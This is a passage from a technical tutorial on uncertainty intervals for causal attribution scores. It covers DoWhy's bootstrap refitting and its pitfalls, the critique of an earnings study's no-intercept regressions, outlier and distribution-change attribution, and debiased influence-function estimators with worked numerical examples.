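Explaining more units does not help either, because every unit's scores depend on the same two fitted equations. If the new coefficient on the second input is 0.2 too high, the mechanism's share is 2 points too high for every unit whose second input stays at 10. The average over 10,000 such units is also 2 points too high.

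Completeness holds within each refit, but the attributions sum to the change that the refitted mechanisms predict, which was 12, 8.4 and 4.2 in the three refits above. These totals need not match the observed change, since a fitted regression rarely reproduces a person's wage exactly. The observed change equals the sum of the attributions plus the change in that person's residual. An analyst can report the change in the residual on a separate line to show how much of the observed change the mechanisms leave unexplained.

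The upper ends of the intervals for the separate scores do not sum to the upper end for their total, and the same goes for the lower ends. In the example with independent errors, the upper ends for the two inputs and the mechanism sum to 16.8, whereas the upper end for the total change is 16.2. To get an interval for a sum, such as the combined share of several inputs, the analyst should add the scores within each refit and take the quantiles of the sums. This is why step 4 keeps the scores from each refit together.

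### Refitting with DoWhy

DoWhy has a function that repeats any computation the user supplies and returns an interval for each result. A companion function refits a causal graph on a random subset of the data for each repetition. The routine for unit-level changes takes two fitted mechanisms instead of a graph, so users must write the refitting step themselves.

An example in DoWhy's guide shows how much refitting matters. It uses 1,000 simulated cases in which Z affects X, and both affect Y, and it estimates the strength of each arrow, which is roughly the amount of variance in Y that the arrow transmits. With refitting, the interval for the arrow from Z to Y runs from 13.4 to 17.7. When the fitted model is held fixed and only the random sampling inside the computation varies, the interval runs from 15.0 to 15.7. The equations that generated the data imply a true strength of 16, which only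 the first interval contains. For the arrow from X to Y, the interval is 42.9 to 50.4 with refitting and 45.0 to 47.6 without. The guide still accepts a fixed model where refitting would take too long, as it can with AutoGluon, where one fit can take hours and 20 can take days.

Twenty is also the default number of rounds, and the default level is 95%. DoWhy's code turns that level into the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores, which enclose only the central 90%. For the mechanism in the linear example, the interval would run from −0.2 to 10.2 instead of from −1.2 to 11.2. With only 20 rounds, these percentiles lie close to the second-lowest and second-highest scores. On average, the range between those two scores contains only about 81% of the scores that an unlimited number of refits would produce. To get a central 95% interval from this code, users can set the level to 0.975 and the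 number of rounds to at least 1,000.

The routine for linear mechanisms also leaves out changes in the intercept, as the credit-score example showed. DoWhy 0.9.1 uses this routine automatically whenever the background mechanism is one of its linear models. These models come from the Python library scikit-learn, whose standard linear regression fits an intercept by default. A user who keeps the default settings will therefore get an incomplete mechanism share without any warning.

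The library's original tests could not have caught this. Kailash Budhathoki's *Add an API for unit change attribution*, which brought the method into DoWhy, includes a test that compares the linear and general routines, but it fits the regressions without an intercept, a case in which the two routines correctly agree. The simplest remedy is to call the general routine directly, since it also accepts linear mechanisms.

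Refitting does not reveal that the intercept was left out, because every round leaves it out again. The omission also distorts the width of the interval. Errors in the slope and intercept tend to offset each other, since a fitted line that is too steep usually has too low an intercept, and leaving out the intercept removes this offset. For example, if a unit has a single input whose mean is four times its standard deviation, and the unit's halfway point lies at that mean, the standard error of the slope's part alone is four times that of the complete mechanism share.

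### The earnings study

Budhathoki and colleagues used learned mechanisms in their earnings study, which attributed 76% of the growth in average log earnings to the mechanism and 24% to the inputs, but they reported no intervals. Their data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They used AER's version, *PSID Earnings Panel Data (1976–1982)*, which is the same panel that Greene used. They fitted one linear regression to the first year and another to the last, predicting log earnings from inputs that included education, experience, weeks worked and whether the person had a white-collar job.

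Average log earnings grew by about 9%, or nearly 0.6 log points, which is roughly 80% more in dollars. Experience contributed more than any other input.

The study justifies the linear mechanisms by their R-squared, the share of variation that a regression explains, which was about 0.99 in both years. That is far too high for a wage regression. Greene's regressions on the full panel, which include an intercept, have R-squared values between 0.27 and 0.40. Greene pooled all seven years, but the test statistics imply that even a separate regression for each year would leave about half of the variation unexplained. The study used a few inputs that Greene did not, such as region and union membership, but these are very unlikely to make up the difference.

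The regressions in the study almost certainly had no intercept, since the published formula for linear mechanisms has none. Common software computes R-squared differently in that case. The Python statistics library statsmodels, for example, measures variation around the mean if the regression has an intercept and around zero if it does not. Log earnings in the panel average 6.68 with a standard deviation of 0.46, so nearly all of their variation around zero is the distance from zero to the mean. Predicting the mean for everybody would give an R-squared of 0.995 on this measure. An R-squared of 0.99 is therefore no evidence that the regressions fit well, and may mean that they fit worse than predicting the mean for everybody.

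Without an intercept, the slopes must account for the general level of earnings as well as the differences between people. Inputs that are large for everyone, such as weeks worked, are therefore likely to get inflated coefficients. For example, if weeks worked accounted for half of the average log earnings of someone who works 50 weeks, each additional week would raise predicted earnings by about 7%. At constant weekly pay, going from 40 to 41 weeks raises a year's earnings by only 2.5%.

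Experience may have too large a share for the same reason. In Greene's main regression with an intercept, the estimated effect of a year of experience is about 0.010 log points. At that rate, the six years between the surveys would account for about a tenth of the growth in log earnings, less than half what the study attributes to the inputs.

The missing intercept also complicates interpreting the mechanism's 76%. Greene tested and rejected the hypothesis that one equation fits all seven years. The test statistics imply that the unexplained sum of squares falls from 587 to 454 if only the intercept may differ between years, and to 450 if all the coefficients may differ. About 98% of the improvement therefore comes from a uniform shift in log earnings, such as inflation would cause. In a regression without an intercept, the slopes must absorb this shift. It can still show up in the mechanism's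 total, but the changes in individual coefficients become hard to interpret. With fitted intercepts and DoWhy's linear routine, the shift would have disappeared from the mechanism's share.

Budhathoki and colleagues consider the 76% reasonable because the coefficient on white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26, which they relate to the many blue-collar workers who moved into poorly paid office jobs. But a fall in this coefficient lowers predicted earnings, by 0.17 log points for someone with a white-collar job in both years. Since the mechanism's share was positive, changes in the other coefficients must explain it, and they must have more than offset this fall.

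The study also explains the largest rise in earnings among the 595 people. This person's log earnings went from 6.2 to 8.3, about an eightfold rise in dollars, while weeks worked went from 40 to 50 and experience from 3 to 9 years. Weeks and experience receive the largest attributions. But the coefficient on weeks is probably too large, and the attributions add up to the predicted rise, not the actual one. Because this person was selected for having the largest rise, they are also likely to have had an unusually large change in the residual, perhaps from a promotion or an error in the reported earnings, neither of which is recorded in the inputs.

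To add intervals to the 76% and 24%, one would repeatedly draw 595 people with replacement, keep each person's 1976 and 1982 rows together, refit both regressions with an intercept and recompute the percentages. Each round should average the scores over the original 595 people if the percentages are meant to describe them, or over the people drawn in that round if the percentages are meant to describe American households.

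Such intervals would probably be fairly narrow. Greene's standard error for the effect of experience, scaled up for 595 rows instead of 4,165, implies a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for the share of growth due to experience. Refitting the study's original regressions would not reveal the missing intercept, since every refit would lack it too.

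## Learned mechanisms joined in a causal graph

A wage equation takes its inputs straight from the survey. In larger systems, the inputs of one mechanism are often the outputs of others. Suppose heavy traffic on a website (Z) increases both the load on its database (X) and the delay its visitors experience (Y), and a loaded database adds to the delay. A causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, would show Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. With each variable expressed as its distance from its normal level, the mechanisms might be

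Z = N_Z

X = 2Z + N_X

Y = 3X + 4Z + N_Y

where the three N's are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. These are the equations of DoWhy's refitting example, in which the variables have no particular meaning.

*DoWhy-GCM* (Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues, 2022) describes the part of the DoWhy library that handles such graphs. Users can supply any mechanism they know, such as revenue = price × units sold, and learn the rest from data, so only the learned mechanisms need refitting on each bootstrap resample.

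### Noise and estimation error

Noise stands for everything that affects a variable besides its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Even someone who knew the equations and the current traffic and load could predict the delay only to within about 2 units, 95% of the time. More data would not narrow that range, because the noise is part of the mechanism.

Estimation error shrinks with more data. With 1,000 rows, a regression estimates the load coefficient of 3 with a standard error of about 0.03 and the traffic coefficient of 4 with a standard error of about 0.07. Four times as many rows would halve both standard errors.

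An attribution interval should reflect only estimation error. If an engineer simulates delays from a fitted graph and reports the middle 95%, that range forecasts future delays but does not measure how well the data determine a score. The refitting loop works as before, except that each round must refit every learned mechanism, including its noise distribution, on the same bootstrap sample of whole rows.

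### Recovering the noise behind one event

One afternoon traffic is 1, load is 6 and the delay is 23. To explain this event, we first solve the equations for the noise terms, which gives N_X = 6 − 2 = 4 and N_Y = 23 − 18 − 4 = 1. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives Y = 10N_Z + 3N_X + N_Y, so traffic accounts for 10 units of the delay, the database's own disturbance for 12 and the remaining noise for 1.

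With learned mechanisms, the residual stands in for the noise, so any error in the fitted function affects every recovered value. If the regression estimated the effect of traffic on load as 2.1 instead of 2, the database's noise would be 3.9, and the shares would be 10.3, 11.7 and 1. They would still sum to 23, because the residuals include whatever the functions don't explain. The unit-level method had to leave the change in the residual out of its attributions, whereas here the residual is one of the causes.

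Recovering the noise value requires an invertible mechanism, meaning that, for given parents, every noise value leads to a different output. DoWhy supports the additive form Y = f(X) + N and the more general Y = g(f(X) + N), where g is invertible. Categorical outputs are a problem because many noise values lead to the same category. Suppose a page times out with probability 0.4. DoWhy represents this with a noise value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the page times out if the value exceeds 0.6. After a timeout, we can infer only that the value was between 0.6 and 1.

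A noise model can fit unlimited data perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip whatever the value of a binary variable X. The noise might determine Y directly, or it might determine whether Y equals X. Both models generate the same data, but if X had been different, Y would have stayed the same under the first model and flipped under the second. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) gives a more realistic example, a simulated reactor. The effect of repairing the cooling is 0.674, 0.760 and 0.972 under three models with the same observational distribution. The effect of correcting the feed is at most 0.216 in every compatible model, so the cooling repair ranks first whichever model is right. Assuming additive noise means choosing one of the compatible models in advance.

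### Attributing an outlier

*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) uses Shapley values to divide an outlier score among a variable's ancestors, the variables upstream of it. The score measures rarity, by default in DoWhy as the negative logarithm of the probability that an ordinary case is at least as extreme. Delays in the example have a standard deviation of about 10.5, so 2.8% are at least as far from normal as a delay of 23, which gives that delay a score of 3.6.

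To divide the score, the method starts with all the noise terms drawn at random, then fixes them one by one at their recovered values, recomputing the probability of a delay this extreme after each step. Once all are fixed, the probability is 1 and the score is 0. Each term's share is the average reduction in the score from fixing it, taken over all orders. The shares are 5.8 for the database, 0.7 for the delay's own noise and −2.9 for traffic.

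Traffic has a negative share even though it added 10 units to the delay. Its value of 1 is quite ordinary, so it helps to explain why the delay was long but not why it was unusual. If we fix traffic at 1 and draw the other noise at random, a delay this extreme has a probability of about 2 in 100,000, compared with 2.8% when traffic is random too.

The result depends on the fitted functions of the target and all its ancestors, which are used to recover the noise and to carry random noise through to the target. It also depends on the tails of the noise distributions, and the data contain little information about those tails. The simulation adds Monte Carlo error. DoWhy uses 5,000 draws by default, and an event with a probability of 2 in 100,000 would usually not occur in any of them.

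In an example from *Rename gcm bootstrap training to fit_and_compute*, DoWhy's maintainer, Bloebaum, refits the graph on random subsets of the normal data and keeps the outlier rows fixed, as the unit-level method does with the unit's inputs. The outlier's recovered noise still changes from round to round because each refit produces different functions.

The method assumes that the functions were working normally during the event. If a software fault had changed how load affects delay, the method would attribute the consequences to noise. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) relaxes this assumption by allowing the strength of the connections to change as well as the noise.

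### Attributing a change in distribution

Suppose instead that the average delay rises by 3 from one period to the next because a software update raised the database's load by 1 at every level of traffic. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) attribute such changes to mechanisms. Here, a variable's mechanism is its conditional distribution given its parents, including the noise. The shares are again Shapley values, computed from the target's distribution as new mechanisms replace old ones. Users can apply the method to the mean, the variance or a measure of the distance between the old and new distributions.

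The method does not have to recover any noise values, because it is not explaining an individual event. It also works for categorical variables, the only kind used in the paper's case study on the difference in income between men and women. But it requires two fitted versions of every mechanism, one for each period, and has to combine old mechanisms with new inputs.

That combination is risky for flexible learners. In the paper's simulations, the true mechanism was a sum of the inputs plus noise, and some of the variables shifted between periods. Linear regression gave scores close to the true values however large the shift was. With boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, the error grew with the shift and the scores varied more. A likely reason is that trees extrapolate badly, so those trained on the old data made poor predictions outside its range.

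As in the unit-level method, mechanisms that did not change still get non-zero scores. In the website example, traffic did not change, but with 1,000 rows per period its estimated share of the change in average delay has a standard error of about 0.45. With 30 rows per period the standard error is about 2.6, almost as large as the real effect of the update. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in data from an online marketplace. Comparisons between months, with about 30 daily observations each, were too unstable to use, so the paper compares whole years instead. It also notes that the method is sensitive to outliers because it simulates noise by resampling residuals.

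The 2021 paper's remedy is to test each mechanism for change first. One pools the two samples, labels each row with its period, and tests whether the variable is independent of the label given the variable's parents. If the test finds no change, the mechanism gets a score of zero, and one can fit it to the pooled data. DoWhy runs such a test by default. Under refitting, though, the test may detect a small but real change in some rounds and miss it in others, so some scores cluster near zero and the rest lie some distance away. Failing to detect a change in 30 rows is also weak evidence that nothing changed.

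Zhou and colleagues suggest fitting fewer mechanisms. If price affects units sold, and revenue is price times units, their method needs only the old relationship between price and units to estimate the contribution of units sold. It uses that relationship to predict how many units would have sold at the new price, subtracts the prediction from the number actually sold, and multiplies the difference by the new price. Because it uses a fixed causal order instead of Shapley averaging, it estimates a slightly different quantity.

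### Repeating the query or refitting the graph

DoWhy's fit_and_compute function refits the graph in each round. The bootstrap_sampling function only repeats the query on the same fitted graph and, despite its name, does not draw bootstrap samples of the data.

The guide's arrow-strength example compares the two, and the strengths can be calculated exactly from the website's equations. According to DoWhy's *Direct Effect*, the strength of an arrow is how much the target's distribution changes when we cut the arrow and feed the target randomly shuffled values of the parent instead. For continuous variables, the default measure is the difference in variance. With traffic and load known, the delay has a variance of 1. Load has a variance of 5, so replacing it with a shuffled copy adds 3² × 5 = 45 to the variance of the delay, and the strength of X → Y is 45. In the same way, the strength of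 Z → Y is 4² × 1 = 16.

The *Direct Effect* guide loosely describes arrow strength as the increase in the variance of Y after removing the arrow. That is true only of Y's variance conditional on its original parents. Cutting either arrow would reduce the overall variance of Y from 110 to 62, because shuffling breaks the link between traffic and load. The library's reference pages confirm that arrow strength compares conditional distributions, so 45 and 16 are the right benchmarks.

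| Arrow | True strength | Interval, graph fixed | Interval, graph refitted | Estimate from another 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 45 | 44.96 to 47.64 | 42.88 to 50.44 | 41.32 |
| Z → Y | 16 | 15.04 to 15.73 | 13.44 to 17.74 | 14.74 |

The fixed-graph interval for Z → Y misses the true value, which is unsurprising because, with 1,000 rows, sampling error alone gives that strength a standard error of about 0.9. The fixed graph's estimate of 15.4 is well within one standard error of the true value. The last column comes from the *Direct Effect* guide, which uses the same equations with newly generated data. Both of its estimates lie outside the fixed-graph intervals.

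The function fit_and_compute refits each mechanism in every round but keeps the type of model that the user or the library chose at the start. In the guide's example, the library bases its choice on data_old, a data set from the previous example, where the causal graph had different arrows. To repeat the library's choice between linear regression and boosted trees in each round, users have to write their own function.

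In the guide's example for distribution changes, each round passes the complete old and new data sets to the function distribution_change, without resampling. As DoWhy's *Attributing Distributional Changes* explains, this function internally fits one copy of the graph to each data set. Every round therefore refits the mechanisms, but on the same rows, so the resulting interval captures randomness in the simulation and in the learners but not sampling error.

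In that example only the mechanism of Z changes, and the interval for its score runs from 0.154 to 0.191. The score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Its true value, derived from the equations, is about 0.21, which is outside the interval. With 1,000 rows per period, the score's standard error from sampling is about 0.03, so an adequate 95% interval would be about three times as wide.

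Wrapping distribution_change in fit_and_compute would not help, because distribution_change would discard the refitted graph and fit its own copies to the full data. Users should instead write a function that draws a random sample of each data set and passes both samples to distribution_change. This can be slow. Zhou and colleagues report that computing resampled intervals for a graph of 34 variables and a year of daily data can take more than ten minutes.

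*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) computes confidence intervals for its language model results from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the input pairs. It separately reports the spread over 12 repetitions of each random intervention as Monte Carlo error.

### Comparing scores that depend on each other

DoWhy computes the percentiles of each score separately. Its documentation warns that this treats the scores as independent, although variables in a chain such as X → Y → Z depend strongly on each other. Each interval can still be correct on its own, but the intervals can mislead users who compare scores or make a claim about all of them at once.

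In the earlier example, the attribution assigns 12 units of the delay of 23 to the database and 10 to traffic. If the engineer had fitted the mechanisms to only 40 rows, the 95% intervals would be roughly 10.5 to 13.5 for the database and 9.0 to 11.0 for traffic. If the errors were independent, the interval for the difference would run from 0.2 to 3.8, and the engineer could conclude that the database contributed more. But overestimating the effect of traffic on load shifts part of the delay from the database to traffic, so the two errors tend to have opposite signs. The correct interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3, which includes zero, so the engineer can't conclude which contributed more.

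Errors in the scores can also be positively correlated, and then the separate intervals may overlap widely even though nearly every refit puts the scores in the same order. The two arrow strengths in the example come from the same regression and the same rows, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.3. The documentation suggests that arrow strengths are free of this problem, but that is true only when each arrow is considered alone.

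To compare two scores, the analyst should subtract them within each refit, just as one adds them for an interval around a sum. Claiming that all the intervals contain their true values requires wider intervals. With 40 scores and independent errors, separate 95% intervals would all contain their true values only about 13% of the time. Raising the level of each interval to 99.875% guarantees at least 95% for the whole set if the individual intervals are accurate. But with 1,600 refits, only about one refit's score would fall beyond each end of an interval, so the ends would be very unreliable.

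A better method considers all the scores from each refit together. For each refit, the analyst divides every score's distance from its point estimate by that score's standard error and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the usual 1.96 in every interval. It would be about 3.2 for 40 independent, normally distributed scores, and smaller if the scores are strongly correlated.

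Rankings need similar care. *gcm.arrow_strength providing different ranking* (ankur-tutlani, 2024), a question to DoWhy's developers, describes a graph of about 40 variables in which one variable moved from 10th to 30th place when the user reran the same query on the same data. The maintainer replied that the strengths were probably nearly equal or too weak, and suggested confidence intervals and a stricter tolerance for the simulation. A stricter tolerance would make the ranking repeatable, but the ranking might still differ on another data set.

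An analyst can rank the scores in every refit and report the range of ranks each variable takes. However, the share of refits in which a variable ranks first is not the probability that it is truly first. If two variables are equally important, one will usually have the higher estimate in the original data by chance, and it will then tend to rank higher in most refits too.

DoWhy's interval function returns only a summary and the endpoints of each interval, and discards the scores from the individual rounds. To compare scores, users can add the differences or ranks to the output of the function they supply, and the library will compute intervals for those too.

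## When the target is a property of the population: intervals from statistical theory

Refitting shows how much a learner's attributions would vary with other data, but not whether they vary around the right value. A linear regression and a set of boosted trees can each give a narrow interval, and the two may not overlap.

A different approach defines the attribution as a quantity that anyone with data on the whole population could compute exactly. The analyst then builds an estimator for that quantity and derives how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value. Fitted models serve only to estimate it, so two analysts with different learners are estimating the same number. They can compare their results, and it is clear what their intervals are supposed to contain.

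### An average that nobody observed

Suppose average hourly wages rose between two years, and we want to know how much of the rise came from more people having degrees.

| | Share of people, old year | Share of people, new year | Average wage, old year | Average wage, new year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 80% | 60% | $20 | $22 |
| Degree | 20% | 40% | $30 | $34 |

The average rose by $4.80, from $22.00 to $26.80. To divide the rise between education and wages, we need two averages that neither survey contains. With the new education mix and the old wages, the average would be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = $24.00. With the old mix and the new wages, it would be $24.40. The change in education therefore adds $2.00 at the old wages and $2.40 at the new ones. Its Shapley value is the mean of the two, $2.20, which leaves $2.60 for the change in wages at each level of education.

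There are two ways to estimate the $24.00 from survey data. Regression predicts old-year wages from education and averages the predictions over the people in the new survey. Reweighting averages the actual wages in the old survey, but counts each graduate twice and everyone else 0.75 times, so that the education mix matches the new year's.

### Plug-in bias

When there are many inputs instead of one, few people share the same values, so the analyst needs a flexible learner. These learners avoid fitting noise by pulling their predictions towards each other. Suppose the learner predicts an old-year wage of $28 for graduates instead of $30. Plugging its predictions into the regression method gives $23.20, which is 80 cents too low. This error is called plug-in bias, and refitting the same learner does not remove it.

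If each survey has 500 people and wages have a standard deviation of $10 within each education group, an unbiased estimate has a standard error of about 55 cents. The bias is about one and a half times the standard error, so a nominal 95% interval with this bias and standard error would contain the true $24.00 only about 69% of the time.

More data can make the coverage worse. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the error of a flexible learner usually shrinks more slowly, perhaps in proportion to n^(−1/3). Going from a thousand people to a million would then cut the standard error by a factor of 32 but the learner's error by only a factor of 10, so the bias would be about three times as large relative to the width of the interval.

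### Influence functions and the correction term

An influence function gives, for each observation, the rate at which a population quantity would change if the population contained slightly more cases like that one. For an ordinary average, it is the observation's value minus the average. For the $24.00, the influence of a person in the old survey is their residual multiplied by their weight. A graduate who earned $40 when the average for graduates was $30 has a residual of 10 and a weight of 2, so their influence is 20. The influence of a person in the new survey is their predicted old-year wage minus $24, which is 6 for a graduate and −4 for anyone else.

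The average of the estimated influence values approximates the error of the plug-in estimate. Adding that average to the plug-in estimate gives

θ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ_new ĝ(Xᵢ) + (1/n₀) Σ_old â(Xᵢ) · [Yᵢ − ĝ(Xᵢ)]

where ĝ is the fitted regression, â is the estimated weight, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the old and new surveys. The first sum is the plug-in estimate and the second is the correction. In the example, graduates in the old survey earned $2 more than predicted, made up 20% of the sample and have a weight of 2. The correction is therefore 0.2 × 2 × 2 = 80 cents, which brings the estimate back to $24.00.

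If the estimated weight were 1.8 instead of 2, the correction would be 72 cents and the estimate would be 8 cents too low. Those 8 cents are the product of the two errors, 0.2 in the weight and $2 in the prediction, averaged over the old survey. The main advantage of the method is that only this product remains. If both errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3), their product shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), which is faster than the standard error does.

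The correction relies on honest residuals. A flexible learner partly memorises the wages it was trained on, so its residuals for those people are too small, and so is the correction. Cross-fitting avoids this:

1. Divide the people in each survey at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside, and fit the regression and the weights on the other four.
3. Use these fits to compute predictions, weights and residuals for the part set aside.
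4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then put all the results into the formula.

The same quantities give the standard error. One divides the variance of the weighted residuals by n₀, divides the variance of the predictions by n₁, adds the two and takes the square root. In the example this is √(125/500 + 24/500), or about 55 cents, so the 95% interval runs from $22.93 to $25.07.

No refitting was necessary, although holding a fitted model fixed gave intervals that were far too narrow in DoWhy's arrow-strength example. Holding the regression fixed would cause the same problem here for the uncorrected estimate, because only the education mix in the new survey would vary, and the standard error would appear to be 22 cents. The correction adds the residuals from the old survey, whose variation reflects the uncertainty in the old-year wages.

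### Several mechanisms in a causal order

In Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, this method is extended to causal graphs with any number of mechanisms. Suppose education (X₁) affects occupation (X₂), and both affect wages (Y). We want the average wage if people at each level of education had chosen occupations as they did in the new year, with everything else as in the old year. The estimator is based on

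E₀[g₁(X₁)] + E₁[a₁(X₁) · (g₂(X₁, X₂) − g₁(X₁))] + E₀[a₂(X₁, X₂) · (Y − g₂(X₁, X₂))]

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new years. The function g₂ predicts old-year wages from education and occupation. The function g₁ predicts the value of g₂ from education alone, using the new data, because that is where people chose occupations in the new way. Averaging g₁ over the old education mix gives the plug-in estimate, and the other two terms correct the errors in g₁ and g₂.

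Each regression is paired with a weight. The weight a₂ measures how much more common an occupation is in the new year among people with the same education, and a₁ measures how much more common a level of education is in the old year. The formula gives the right answer if at least one member of each pair is right, so it still works when g₂ and a₁ are both wrong, but not when g₂ and a₂ are. An error in g₂ doesn't necessarily make g₁ wrong, since g₁ only has to predict the g₂ the analyst used.

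One can estimate the weights by training a classifier to predict which year a person comes from. In the earlier example, 200 of the 300 graduates in the pooled data come from the new survey, so the odds are 2 to 1. Because the surveys are equally large, the weight is also 2. If the classifier could tell with certainty that some people come from the new year, for instance because their occupation did not exist in the old year, their odds would be infinite and the weights unusable. The regression would have no relevant data for those people either.

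Users need to know a valid causal order of the variables, but not every arrow in the graph. The method also assumes that the graph is the same in both samples and that no unobserved variable that differs between the samples affects both the inputs and the outcome.

In their main simulation, Quintas-Martinez and colleagues drew 1,000 observations for each of two periods and changed all three mechanisms from one period to the next. From their equations, the true Shapley value of the outcome's own mechanism is about −0.65. The table shows the mean absolute error of three estimators of this value. To make a component wrong, the researchers left out its squared terms.

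| | Regression only | Reweighting only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components right | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Weights wrong | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Regression wrong | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Both wrong | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Neural networks | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.079 | 0.041 |

The combined estimator did about as well with neural networks as with the correct equations. But when both components were wrong, its error for one of the counterfactual averages was 0.113, compared with 0.059 for reweighting alone.

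A second simulation used chains of 10 to 100 variables and the Lasso, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. Although the models were of the right type, the combined estimator did better than either method alone. With 10 variables, its largest error across the mechanisms averaged 0.030, compared with 0.051 for regression and 0.041 for reweighting. With 100 variables, the figures were 0.044, 0.053 and 0.055. Shrinkage is a likely reason for the difference, since it causes plug-in bias even in a model of the right type.

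These simulations measured the error of the estimates, not the coverage of the intervals. The proof that the intervals are valid requires both the regressions and the weights to approach the truth as the sample size n grows, and the product of their errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. If one component stays wrong, robustness can still keep the estimate close to the true value, but the theory no longer guarantees the interval's coverage.

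Shapley values combine many counterfactual averages, whose errors are correlated. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues account for these correlations with a multiplier bootstrap. Each round draws a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 for every observation, multiplies it by the observation's centred influence value, and averages the results to get a simulated error. Using the same random numbers for every counterfactual average preserves the correlations. A thousand rounds take little time because nothing has to be retrained.

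The first stage can still take a lot of computation. With ten explanatory variables, the exact Shapley values require 2,048 averages. Only two of these can be read directly from the data, and each of the others may require fitting up to 20 models. Following a single causal order requires far fewer averages.

They applied the method to the wages of 18,137 men and 14,382 women in the United States in 2015. Women earned $7.91 an hour less on average. Women's higher level of education narrowed the gap, their occupations widened it by slightly more, and most of the gap came from differences in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. The study reports a standard error of 0.01 for the overall gap, which is probably a misprint. With samples of this size, a standard error that small would require hourly wages to have a standard deviation of about $1, but college graduates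 earned $12.60 more than high-school graduates.

The study used 40% of the data to fit the models, 10% to calibrate the classifier's probabilities and 50% to compute the estimates. Cross-fitting would have let every person contribute to the final averages, reducing the standard errors by up to about 30%.

### Averages of SHAP scores

Data scientists often rank inputs by their mean absolute SHAP score, the average size of an input's score, ignoring its sign. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals for this average and for the mean squared score. They use the interventional approach to define scores for the true regression function (the expected outcome given the inputs) rather than for a fitted model.

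The squared score is the easier case. If a person's true score is φ and the estimate is off by a small amount e, the square is off by about 2φe. One correction term removes this error on average, and another removes the effect of errors in the underlying regression. The remaining error from the scores is of order e², which is negligible if e shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), a rate many flexible learners can achieve. The estimator averages over pairs of people because each score compares a person with randomly chosen others.

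The absolute value has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. Many people may have scores at or near zero, since an input can matter for some people and not others. For someone whose true score is zero, an error in either direction makes the absolute score positive. If an input is irrelevant and the errors in its scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, its estimated mean absolute score will be about 0.08 instead of zero.

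Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |φ| with |φ| · tanh(β|φ|), a smooth function that is close to |φ| except near zero. With β = 10, a score of 0.5 is practically unchanged, while a score of 0.01 becomes about 0.001. A small β biases the average downwards, and a large β brings back the kink. Letting β grow with the sample size at a suitable rate solves both problems.

The valid growth rate for β depends on how strongly the scores concentrate near zero. In the ordinary case where their density near zero is bounded, β must grow faster than n^(1/4) but slower than n^(1/2). A larger β requires more accurate scores, so their error must shrink faster than n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/4). For 10,000 people, these rates are about 0.03 and 0.1, apart from constant factors. This stricter requirement is a good reason to prefer the mean squared score when either summary would do. The theory also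 doesn't determine β for a particular data set, because 10 and 50 could both belong to sequences that grow at a valid rate.

If an input is irrelevant for everyone, the estimate and its estimated variance both tend to zero, and the usual normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest putting a floor under the variance, which keeps the interval valid but may make it too wide. Their printed formula takes the smaller of the estimated variance and the floor, but their argument only works with the larger.

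Their experiments tested how accurately neural networks can learn the scores, not how often the intervals contain the true average. With 20,000 observations, the mean squared error was 0.141 for a corrected method that used all the data in both of its stages, and 0.288 for an uncorrected method that split the data between the two stages. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the methods also used different amounts of data at each stage. The corrected method also benefited from assuming that the inputs were normally distributed, which was true in the simulation.

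### Differences in treatment effects

A doctor may want to know which patient characteristics determine how much a treatment helps. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) takes the difference between a patient's expected treatment effect and the average effect, and uses Shapley values to divide it among the patient's characteristics. The paper uses the observational approach, so correlated characteristics can share credit.

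These scores differ from patient to patient, and standard theory cannot provide an influence function for a single patient's score. If characteristics such as age and antibody level are continuous, nobody else in the data has exactly the same values, so the estimate has to use data from similar patients. Morzywołek and colleagues instead study smoothed scores, which replace each patient's score with an average over all patients that gives more weight to similar ones. For suitable weighting functions, the smoothed scores are zero everywhere only if the original scores are. A test on the smoothed scores can therefore show whether a characteristic matters for anyone.

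The test uses a bootstrap that keeps all the fitted regressions and treatment probabilities fixed. The researchers estimate the influence function once for every patient, draw patients with replacement, and average the influence function over those drawn. The difference between this average and the average over all the original patients simulates the sampling error. A bootstrap in a paper on attribution thus doesn't necessarily refit the learners. Keeping them fixed is justified here only because the estimator includes a correction term.

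In simulations with 250 to 2,000 patients, the test kept the rate of false positives close to the intended level, but often missed real effects in the smaller samples. Averaging over 40 random orders of the characteristics worked about as well as the exact Shapley value. The researchers also compared the test with an earlier method by Hines and colleagues, using a simpler measure of importance. The earlier method produced too many false positives at these sample sizes. It was better at detecting effects that varied abruptly with a characteristic, and worse at detecting smooth ones.

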